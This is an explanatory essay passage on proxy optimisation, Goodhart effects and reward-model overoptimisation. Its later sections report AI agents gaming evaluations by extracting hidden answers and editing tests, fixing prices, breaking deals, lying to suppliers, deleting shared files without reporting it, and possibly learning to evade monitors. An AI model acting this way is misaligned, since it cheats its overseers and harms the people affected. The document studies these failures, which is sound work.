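In the paper's example, a company that recommends content wants to maximise the sum of four things: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Their squares can add up to at most 100, so the best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The company includes only revenue and engagement quality in its proxy. If none of the four can fall below zero, maximising the proxy gives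 about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement quality and zero for diversity and well-being, for a total of about 14.1.

This is a version of Russell's remark about unconstrained variables that states conditions instead of saying "often." The most doubtful condition is that every feature always competes with the others for the resource. A factory manager who wants a high margin this year still needs machines that run, so she has a reason to maintain them up to a point even if nobody measures their state of repair. The model leaves out features that help the proxy in this way, as careful work does when the technician's two tasks support each other.

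### An example with two features

The philosopher Sven Neth uses a smaller example to show when the loss of unmentioned features matters. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, supposes that the goal is *x* + *y* and the proxy is *x*. He suggests happiness for *x* and beauty, which is harder to measure, for *y*. Neither can fall below zero, and the shared limit is:

2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20

Each further unit of *x* uses twice as much of the limit as the one before. The best point therefore has equal amounts of both, about 3.32 each, for a total of 6.64. Maximising *x* pushes *y* down to 0, which still uses 1 of the 20 because 2^0 = 1. The remaining 19 allows *x* to reach about 4.25, so the goal is also about 4.25.

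This is a loss for someone who started at (3, 3), where the goal is 6, but a small gain for someone who started at (2, 2), where the goal is 4. The table follows the second case, on the assumption that the system uses up any spare resource before it takes anything from *y*.

| *x* (the proxy) | *y* | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.1 | 1.51 | 5.61 |
| 4.2 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
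| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The turning point is at *x* = 4. Doubling the proxy from 2 to 4 adds 2 to the goal, and raising it another 6% removes 1.75 of that gain. Anyone who compared only the start and the end would conclude that the proxy had worked and miss that stopping slightly earlier would have been much better.

Leaving *y* out of the proxy does far more damage than giving it too little weight. Maximising 2*x* + *y* would give a goal value of 6.47, very close to the best possible, and even 10*x* + *y* would give 5.05. So it may be worth adding a rough measure of a neglected feature even if nobody can agree on its weight.

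### When does maximising the proxy do harm?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a general condition, *compactness*, under which maximising an incomplete proxy must end badly. It requires that, for any value of the goal, the states that are at least that good and within the shared limit form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen value. This tends to hold when each feature has diminishing returns or becomes steadily harder to increase.

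They prove that compactness holds exactly when every incomplete proxy can be arbitrarily harmful, provided that a feature the proxy omits can fall far enough. In Neth's example, suppose *y* could fall to −10 instead of stopping at 0. Maximising *x* would then raise *x* only from 4.25 to 4.32 but lower the goal from 4.25 to −5.68. The system would give up 10 units of *y* for 0.07 of *x* because the proxy doesn't include *y*.

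Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it doesn't imply that maximising the proxy will do harm, given the floors that actually exist. His example satisfies compactness, yet someone who starts at (2, 2) ends up better off, because *y* cannot fall below zero.

The compactness condition is too strong because it rules out any goal with a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose we replace *x* + *y* with a formula that ranks every state in the same order but always gives a value between 0 and 1. Maximising *x* still leads to the same corner, which is still worse than (3, 3). But every state now scores above zero, so the set of possible states that score at least zero has no bound (the condition ignores the floors), and the condition fails. Since rescaling the goal can make the condition fail without changing which states are better, the condition cannot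 be what makes the proxy harmful.

He proposes two replacements:

- *Minimal Balance*: wherever the goal is at its highest possible value, at least one unmentioned feature is above its floor. Maximising the proxy then never gives the best result.
- *Actual Balance*: some unmentioned feature is above its floor today, and every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than they are now.

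In the example, Minimal Balance holds from any starting point because the best point has a *y* of 3.32. Actual Balance holds from (3, 3), because no state with *y* at zero is worth more than 4.25, but it fails from (2, 2).

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its own conclusion. The theorem shows that the unmentioned features will reach their floors, and the condition is that this would be worse than today. But that makes it useful in practice, because it identifies what a manager needs to find out. At a help desk, that is whether customers would be worse off than they are now if staff did the least careful work they could get away with. This is the second step of extreme-case reasoning, applied to each thing the metric leaves out. The answer depends on the floors, some of which are set outside the organisation, such as by the staffing rules for American nursing homes.

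Neth also suggests a way to decide whether a better measure is worth finding. In his example, maximising the proxy instead of the true goal loses about 2.4. Finding and maximising the true goal is worthwhile if the resources required are worth less than that in the same units, even when maximising the proxy would improve on the current situation.

All of these results describe where the process ends in the long run, but not how quickly it gets there or whether the goal rises first. A manager who stops early may never see the harm. Neth accepts this, but thinks it would be foolish to rely on the harm being slow to arrive.

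The results also cover only proxies that omit features of the goal. The theorem doesn't apply to a proxy that counts every feature but gives some the wrong weight. It does apply to a proxy that shares no features with the goal and merely tends to rise with it. Neth suggests this helps explain why such correlations disappear when the proxy is optimized.

### How much would a designer have to specify?

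A designer could try to avoid omissions by describing the goal in more detail. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy calculate a minimum for the detail needed. In their model, the designer describes what she wants before anyone knows which outcomes will be possible. The AI system then learns everything about its environment and chooses whatever scores highest on the description.

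In this model, a result counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between two baselines. The higher baseline is a robot that acts at random, which will probably fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. The lower is a superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen objective and could rearrange the world beyond recognition, so the danger comes from the robot's competence.

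In the simplest version, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and each has the same small chance of being attainable. The minimum is:

information needed ≥ (1 ÷ chance that an outcome is attainable) × *D*

Here *D* is the KL divergence between the share of safe results the designer requires and the share of all outcomes that are safe. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe and the designer wants a safe result 90% of the time, *D* is about 8.5 bits.

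| Chance that an outcome is attainable | Minimum information |
|---|---|
| Certain | 8.5 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,500 bits |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8.5 million bits, or about one megabyte |

The minimum grows because the designer needs backups in case an outcome turns out to be impossible. If you send a friend to book a restaurant, and each one you like has a 1 in 20 chance of a free table, you would need to name about 20, on average, before your friend found a table. Similarly, if each safe outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the designer has to identify about a million safe outcomes.

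One megabyte is not much, so the formula alone doesn't show that safe objectives are unattainable. The paper's argument that they are depends on estimates for a coding agent that manages an electricity grid's software. Describing a single outcome for such an agent might take terabytes, and the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are rough guesses, so the conclusion is also uncertain.

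In the same example, if the agent's reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated tests, it could loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer who thought of this could forbid it, but she could not list every other way the agent might fail.

### Do the assumptions hold?

The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, which is clearly false in most cases. Someone who learns that a blackout on Tuesday is bad can infer that a blackout on Wednesday is bad too, so a short instruction can rule out an enormous number of outcomes.

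*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* partly relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. All the outcomes in a group have the same value, but the groups' values are still independent of each other. The formula is the same, except that it now uses the chance that a group is attainable. The researchers argue that this chance may be just as small, but their calculation assumes that a group's outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable.

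The answer is very different if outcomes within a group are attainable independently of one another. If a group contains a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the chance that at least one is attainable is about 63%, so the multiplier in the formula falls from a million to about 1.6. Real groups presumably lie between these two cases. It therefore matters a great deal how far an AI system can generalise from what people tell it, and the researchers leave most of that question to future work.

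The theorem also covers only objectives based solely on outcomes, not on how the system brought them about. It doesn't cover objectives that apply to actions directly, such as training a system to imitate what people do. Similarly, a help desk can forbid staff to close a case without the customer's agreement, and it doesn't need to foresee everything that might follow from closing the case. But rules about actions work best when people already know which actions are good, and a designer who wants a cure for cancer could recognise one without knowing the steps to develop it.

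Many current AI systems don't clearly fit the model either. Developers often train a system on rewards for a limited time and then release it without further training. Such a system may not be maximising anything when people use it, and the researchers say future work should establish when such systems are safe.

Goldilocks' law, their result that some proxy helps if the system's capability is limited, rests on different assumptions. The proof uses a proxy that is a small multiple of the true reward plus a lot of random noise. The system starts from a harmless policy and is penalised for moving away from it. Because the noise is unrelated to the true reward, it cancels out on average during the first slight push, and the true reward improves. If that proxy also contains less information than the minimum for safety, it can help under weak optimisation but be catastrophic under strong optimisation.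 The proof guarantees only that some gain exists, which may be tiny, and it doesn't show where the gain ends.

### Remedies and what they require

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares an AI system's reward to a commercial contract. Complete contracts are routinely impossible or too expensive to write, so the parties sometimes leave gaps and expect a court with better information to fill them later. Most proposed remedies for incomplete proxies also rely on someone intervening later, and they differ in what that person has to measure. The table applies these remedies to Neth's example, starting from (2, 2) and again assuming that the system wastes nothing.

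| Rule | Final goal | What someone has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise *x* | 4.25 | *x* |
| Maximise *x* but keep *y* at 2 | 6 | *x*, and whether *y* has changed |
| Maximise *x*, and stop when the goal falls | about 6 | *x*, and whether the goal is rising or falling |
| Keep switching the proxy to whichever feature adds more | 6.64 | *x*, *y*, and which of them currently adds more to the goal |

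Keeping the unmentioned features constant works because any improvement in the others then improves the goal. This is easy with one unmentioned feature, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to avoid affecting a large set of features when nobody knows what all of them are.

Changing the proxy over time can work better than keeping it fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's *sensitivity* as how much the goal gains per unit of the shared resource spent on that feature. At (4, 2), *y* is four times as sensitive as *x*, so the proxy should now reward *y* instead. They prove that if the proxy always counts the most and least sensitive features, and the system leaves all the others unchanged, the goal converges to its best possible value.

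If the system can affect the unmentioned features, the analysis must also assume that it doesn't waste resources. Otherwise the system might destroy a great deal of *y* for a negligible gain in *x*, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. The person in charge must also update the proxy faster than the system can do damage.

Neth objects that working out sensitivities requires measuring every feature and the goal itself, and that anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. This is a serious problem for the proof, but less serious for the general approach. A firm could learn from a small sample of repairs that its technicians now close cases quickly and that lasting repairs matter more, without working out exact sensitivities. Neth himself thinks changing the proxy can sometimes help.

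He also describes a less demanding approach, *chill optimisation*, in which people push the best available proxy, stop if the goal starts to fall, and then look for a better proxy. They need to know only whether things are getting better or worse, but even that can be difficult, because the goal may be falling for an unrelated reason, such as a natural disaster, while the proxy is still helping. With an AI system, the approach also depends on the system letting people switch it off.

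Delay may be the greatest practical difficulty. Suppose *x* rises by 0.1 a month in Neth's example, and the manager learns of changes in the goal three months late. The goal starts to fall when *x* passes 4, but by the time the manager finds out, *x* has reached 4.25 and *y* is already at zero. A firm that cuts maintenance may not see the first breakdown for years.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy suggest that an AI system could keep learning what people want while it works, by asking about outcomes it is unsure of. Their minimum for the information a designer must provide is large because she has to plan for outcomes that may never be possible. If she could wait until the system had found out what was possible, she would need to judge only those outcomes, which could greatly reduce the information required. The researchers have not yet shown when this would prevent a catastrophe, and it would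 still depend on people recognising a bad outcome before the system brought it about.

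## What has been measured when AI systems are optimised against a proxy?

Managers can rarely measure the goal at every level of pressure, so much of the evidence about turning points in organisations is indirect. AI researchers can avoid this problem by choosing an artificial goal that a computer can score. They can then optimise a proxy as far as they like and measure how the score on the goal changes.

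### A large model in place of human judgement

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the experiment that most later work builds on. In ordinary RLHF, a reward model stands in for people's judgements. Asking people to judge responses at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which they called the gold model. They recorded which of two responses the gold model scored higher, and used up to 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

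They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes *n* responses and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself is changed step by step so that its responses score higher on the proxy.

Gao and colleagues measured optimisation pressure using the KL divergence, which is how far the optimised model's probabilities had moved from the starting model's. The unit is the *nat* when the logarithms are natural. If a model stops giving the worse half of its responses and gives each of the others twice as often, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats. For small changes, doubling the change roughly quadruples the divergence, so they took the square root and called it the distance, *d*.

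Best-of-*n* sampling has an exact formula:

KL divergence = log *n* − (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*

If the response selected using the proxy always came from the top 1/*n* of responses, each response in that group would become *n* times as likely, and the divergence would be log *n*. The best of *n* samples sometimes falls outside that group, so the actual divergence is a little lower.

| Responses compared | KL divergence (nats) | Distance *d* |
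|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 |

Pressure grows very slowly with *n*. Comparing 60,000 responses instead of 1,000 adds only 30% to the distance.

### Where the two curves turn

The gold score rose at first and then fell under both methods, while the proxy score kept rising. If the starting model's average gold score is zero, these formulas fit the averages well:

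- best of *n*: gold score = *d* × (*α* − *βd*)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = *d* × (*α* − *β* log *d*)

A larger *α* makes the score rise faster, and a larger *β* makes it start falling sooner. Both coefficients depend on the reward model and the method.

The turning point is where the slope is zero. For best-of-*n*, the slope is *α* − 2*βd*, which is zero at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), where the gold score is *α*²/(4*β*). For reinforcement learning, the slope is *α* − *β* log *d* − *β*, which is zero at *d* = exp(*α*/*β* − 1), where the gold score is *β* times that distance.

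The following table uses invented values of *α* and *β*.

| | Best of *n* | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| *α* and *β* | 1 and 0.2 | 1 and 0.4 |
| Turning point | *d* = 2.5 | *d* = 4.48 |
| KL divergence there | 6.25 nats | 20.1 nats |
| Gold score there | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | 5 | 12.2 |

In this example, best-of-*n* sampling reaches its turning point at about 1,400 responses.

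The turning point for reinforcement learning is very sensitive to *β*. If *β* is 0.35 instead of 0.4, the turning point moves from 4.48 to 6.41. But if the formula is right, a developer who stopped at 4.48 anyway would lose only about 5% of the best possible gold score, because the curve is nearly flat around its top.

The evidence for the best-of-*n* formula is good. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results only up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. They acknowledge that the formula for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to the starting model, because its slope is infinite at zero distance.

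In an explainer on best-of-*n* sampling, OpenAI reports that in settings such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached a divergence of about 10 nats from the original model before the true objective began to fall. Choosing the best of 60,000 responses also gives a divergence of about 10 nats, but the results may not be equally good, because reinforcement learning needs far more divergence for the same improvement. Divergences are therefore comparable only within one method.

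### A sponge or a pothole

One of the questions in the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy, which had 12 million parameters, picked these answers as *n* increased:

| Responses compared | Answer chosen | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

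Individual questions don't follow the smooth average curve, and this one ends with its highest gold score. Most people would say that the sponge is the right answer, but the gold model gave the pothole a higher score. The gold model is itself a proxy for human judgement, so the experiment cannot detect any harm that the gold score doesn't reflect. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

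### Bigger proxies and more data

Larger reward models were better proxies. For reinforcement learning, the same *α* worked for every size of proxy, while *β* fell steadily as the proxy grew. A lower *β* delays the turning point and raises the gold score there. In the invented example, reducing *β* from 0.4 to 0.35 raises the best gold score from 1.79 to 2.24.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones didn't.

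A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. This is some evidence against the idea that a more capable agent always exploits a proxy sooner. But it comes from only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues thought that none of their models was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warn that their curves may not hold for models that are.

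They also tested the usual KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the penalty, training settled closer to that model, but the gold score at any given distance didn't improve, so the penalty worked like stopping early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall in the gold score mostly to extremal failure. Optimised responses become unlike the ones the proxy learned from, and a feature that used to indicate quality, such as length, stops doing so. Independent, normally distributed noise would only have slowed the improvement. Heavy-tailed noise could cause a fall, but this explanation seems less likely because Kwa and colleagues found mostly light tails in other reward models.

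### How later work has changed the picture

Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods also overoptimise. With GPT-4's preferences as the goal, the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for length, a known weakness, didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse.

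Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the quality of responses is normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*, and the improvement can't exceed

*σ* × √(2 × min(*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)))

where *K* is the permitted KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because *M* comparisons reveal something about at most 2*M* responses, and the best of many normal draws improves only slowly as their number grows, as it did for the firm choosing among contractors.

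Their experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each amount of data, they found the value of *n*, up to 8,192, that gave the best gold score. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in these best scores, compared with 99.0% for log *M* and 80.3% for √*M*. These results show strongly diminishing returns but barely distinguish the proposed rule from a plain logarithm. The proposed rule fit significantly better with larger proxies and error-free comparisons.

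The practical advice is to let a model move further from its starting point only in line with the logarithm of the amount of data. Increasing the number of comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000 roughly doubles log *M* and raises its square root by 40%. However, the formula only puts a ceiling on the gain and doesn't predict how much performance on the goal will fall if a developer moves the model too far. Each peak in the experiment was also found from the gold score, which a developer with a real goal can't see.

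Another remedy is to collect fresh data during training. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a distance *d* into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, should add *βd* log *k* to the gold score, assuming that *α* and *β* stay the same in every round. In the invented example, three rounds would raise the score at *d* = 4.48 from 1.79 to 3.76. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested the idea with another simulated gold model. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

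### How often does the goal fall at all?

The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes overoptimisation as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes. Overoptimisation is much less consistent in simpler systems.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained agents in small artificial worlds, such as a grid of squares or a path beside a cliff. In each world, they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the goal, and mixed the two in different proportions to make better and worse proxies. They increased the optimisation pressure on each proxy. Across 30,400 data points, the score on the goal rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments.

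That figure counts even tiny falls and depends on which worlds and proxies the researchers chose, so it doesn't give the odds for any real metric. But at least in these worlds, an imperfect proxy can often be pushed to its maximum without causing such a fall.

Their explanation for the falls is geometric. They describe an agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. Each possible behaviour is a point inside a shape with flat sides. A reward function corresponds to a direction, and the agent earns more reward the further its point lies in that direction. Training moves the point roughly in the proxy's direction until it hits a side, then along that side in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest.

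Suppose the shape is two-dimensional and the proxy's direction is due east. The agent moves east until it meets a wall that runs south-east, then follows the wall.

| Movement | Proxy gain per step | Goal gain if the goal points 30° north of east | Goal gain if it points 60° north of east |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| South-east, along the wall | 0.71 | 0.26 | −0.26 |

Both goals improve while the agent moves freely. Once it follows the wall, its direction is 75° from one goal's and 105° from the other's. The first goal keeps improving, but the second gets worse because the angle is more than 90°. A proxy whose direction is closer to the goal's is therefore less likely to cause a fall in the goal. More pressure makes a fall more likely because each new wall turns the agent further from the proxy's direction.

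### The price of stopping early

Karwowski and colleagues use this geometry to work out when to stop. A developer first has to decide on the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the goal. The rule is to stop as soon as

proxy gain per step < sin(largest plausible angle) × greatest possible gain per step

In the example, the greatest possible gain per step is 1. If the angle could be as large as 60°, the threshold is 0.87. The gain along the wall is only 0.71, so the developer stops at the wall. If the angle is at most 30°, the threshold is 0.5, so training continues. Both decisions are right for the goals in the table.

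But the developer knows only the size of the angle, not which side the goal is on. If the goal pointed 60° south of east, following the wall would lead almost straight towards it and gain 0.97 per step, but the rule would still stop training at the wall. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall but lost 10% to 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the goal.

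Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. The rule also fails if the real angle is larger than the developer assumed. Estimating the angle takes some independent judgement of the true reward, perhaps an expert's assessment of a sample of cases.

### One evaluation, three very different answers

The artificial experiments had a reliable score for the goal itself. People who evaluate AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a code editor) often have only an automatic test, which an agent can sometimes pass without doing the task. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that developers have begun to encounter this kind of reward hacking as they rely more on reinforcement learning for work such as programming.

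METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, encountered the problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

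| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator leaves out the cheating attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants to know what work the model will deliver, but it may understate what the model could have done honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all of METR's data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

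METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to review and approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions. OpenAI also admits in its system card to "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results", according to R&D World.

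In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. ITHome's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* describes them as looking for answers to the test, but METR's investigation in August found that their main motive seemed to be an interest in how the scorer worked.

### Comparing models' cheating rates

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives agents from 13 leading models tasks on which they can cheat by skipping a verification step, inferring the answer from nearby data, or tampering with the functions that evaluate them.

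Rates varied widely between models in two recent sets of tests. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives results from CheatBench, which the non-profit Center for AI Safety released in the autumn of 2026. The AI safety company Gray Swan published its own figures in December, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists several of them.

| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
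|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | not listed | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | not listed |
| DeepSeek | 75% | not listed |
| Google's Gemini | 75% | 62.8% (3.8 Flash) |
| xAI's Grok | 78% | 50.9% (4.7) |

Cheating rates differed widely between developers in both tests, so making models more capable does not inevitably lead to a high cheating rate. But the figures depend on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated almost three times as often on CheatBench as in Gray Swan's scenarios, and Gemini and Grok swapped positions in the ranking.

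Gray Swan used 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent did free up space, but it ignored what the other team needed, so this is a case of an unmentioned feature. Gray Swan says it funds its public assessments itself and keeps editorial control (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*).

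In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) looked for agents that cheated by writing programs with hard-coded answers or by editing the test files. A language model acting as judge was very effective at catching clear cases, while adding hidden tests helped very little.

A low cheating rate might also mean that a model has learned to hide its cheating. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse problems. METR says it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. In IT Brew's report, Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, similarly says that when a model is monitored during training, evading the monitor may be the most efficient way for it to earn its reward. The detected cheating rate is a proxy for honesty, and developers who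 train against it may get models that are better at hiding their cheating but no more honest.

According to ITHome, research that Anthropic published in August found that models that learned to cheat in training later showed more serious misaligned behaviour. If so, even cheating that looks harmless is worth preventing.

### Agents that run a vending business

Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, comes close to the ordinary case of a manager with a profit target. An AI agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version includes suppliers who try to exploit the agent, and each model's score is its average over five runs.

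According to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the agent's only instruction is to "do whatever it takes" to end the year with as much money in the bank as possible. The bank balance is the proxy. An owner who gave this instruction would presumably also want the business to keep its promises and obey the law, but the balance measures neither, except when a broken promise costs money. From the extreme case, we would expect an agent that is good at raising the balance to break promises and laws whenever doing so makes money.

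Futurism reports that in a version of Vending-Bench where competing agents run vending machines at the same location, Claude formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Claude also deliberately sent rivals to expensive suppliers. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in later tests, which also included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Claude Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Fable 5 also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

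In a test in the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 competed in a vending simulation set on a San Francisco street. The agents could email each other under pseudonyms. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, and Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) adds that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, far more than the others, and lied to suppliers.

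Retail Systems claims that Claude Opus 5 won only because it lied and broke deals. A single win can't show that, because it might have earned as much by trading honestly. In an earlier contest, however, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 without deceiving anyone, according to Distill Intelligence's summary of Andon Labs' posts. So it is unclear whether misconduct raises a model's balance at all, or whether some models resort to it even when it doesn't help.

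### Does the wording of the target matter?

An agent told to do "whatever it takes" has some reason to treat price-fixing as allowed. METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Mazeika says simple instructions such as "Do your own work" are sometimes effective. Adding a few words to the prompt may therefore restore part of the goal that the target leaves out.

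Agents sometimes break explicit rules. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests whether agents will knowingly violate a constraint to improve a performance indicator. Nobody in these scenarios asks the agent to do anything wrong, so the only pressure comes from the target.

How hard the target is to reach may also matter. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) includes a control case in which an agent under little pressure refuses to continue when it finds that it cannot finish its task without breaking a safety rule. One case can't show how common this is, but the agent's position resembles that of technicians who lose nothing by missing a utilisation target, rather than those who lose their jobs.

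Andon Labs could help distinguish these explanations by running the same models on Vending-Bench with the original instruction and with one that adds "without breaking the law or your agreements". If the cartels disappeared, the cause would be that the original instruction left out part of what the owner wanted. If they continued, a more complete instruction would not be enough, and the owner would also need a way to check what the agent does.

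## Where does reasoning from the extreme mislead?

The vending tests only partly matched the extreme case. Some agents cheated, but GPT-5.5 reportedly won one contest without deceiving anyone. Imagining the extreme shows what a target permits, which may differ from what people or AI systems will do.

### The next step may still be a good one

A hospital whose beds were always full would be dangerous. But a manager at 80% occupancy can't tell from that whether to admit one more patient, and no one could infer the 92.5% threshold in the German study from it.

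*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small example in which true reward starts to fall at very different levels of optimisation for two proxies of the same goal. A system chooses among five possible outputs with known true rewards, so every result can be calculated exactly. Without optimisation, the average true reward is 0.31. As optimisation towards one proxy increases, the average rises to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. Under the other proxy, it falls from the start. A developer should therefore optimise for the first proxy only up to a point, and not at all for the second.

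Still, if results on the real goal would be worse at the metric's extreme than they are today, they must decline somewhere along the way. A manager who means to keep pushing the metric therefore needs a way to notice the decline, even if the next step is safe.

### Budgets and rules may stop the push

In the earlier invented example, the goal equals *x* − *x*²/20 and peaks at a pressure of 10. If the budget runs out at a pressure of 8, the goal reaches 4.8 and never falls, so the drop to zero that would occur at 20 is irrelevant.

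Rival goals and rules can also keep a proxy from being pushed to its extreme. If a factory's insurer requires maintenance twice a year, a manager trying to raise profit margins cannot cut maintenance to nothing. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* acknowledges that most examples of reward hacking in earlier research were benign, and that designers could typically fix the objective.

But obstacles can change. If the budget in the example doubles to allow a pressure of 16, the goal drops to 3.2. Neth accepts that a lack of control might prevent harm but thinks it unwise to count on this, because unrelated changes can also move the world away from the conditions in which a proxy worked. A manager can allow for both possibilities by repeating the exercise at the furthest point the firm could reach in the next few years, and again whenever a budget or rule changes.

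### An unlisted route may come first

The prediction of which failure begins first covers only the routes on the list. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects some that few people would have listed. Simulated creatures that evolved to walk fast grew large legs and fell over. Others, which had to swim or crawl, gained free energy by exploiting errors in how the simulator handled collisions.

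People can notice damage without foreseeing its cause. An airline that records how late each passenger reaches their destination will detect the delays caused by cancelled flights, abandoned connections and tricks nobody thought of. The list of things the metric doesn't count is therefore more dependable than the list of ways to game it, though the first list can also be incomplete.

### People may refuse to game the metric

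The thought experiment can mislead because it assumes that people will take the easiest route to a better score, and many don't. Doctors under the four-hour target could have sent sick patients home untreated, yet the target appears to have saved lives. Professional standards, fear of being caught and ordinary decency deter people from some routes that would otherwise be easy.

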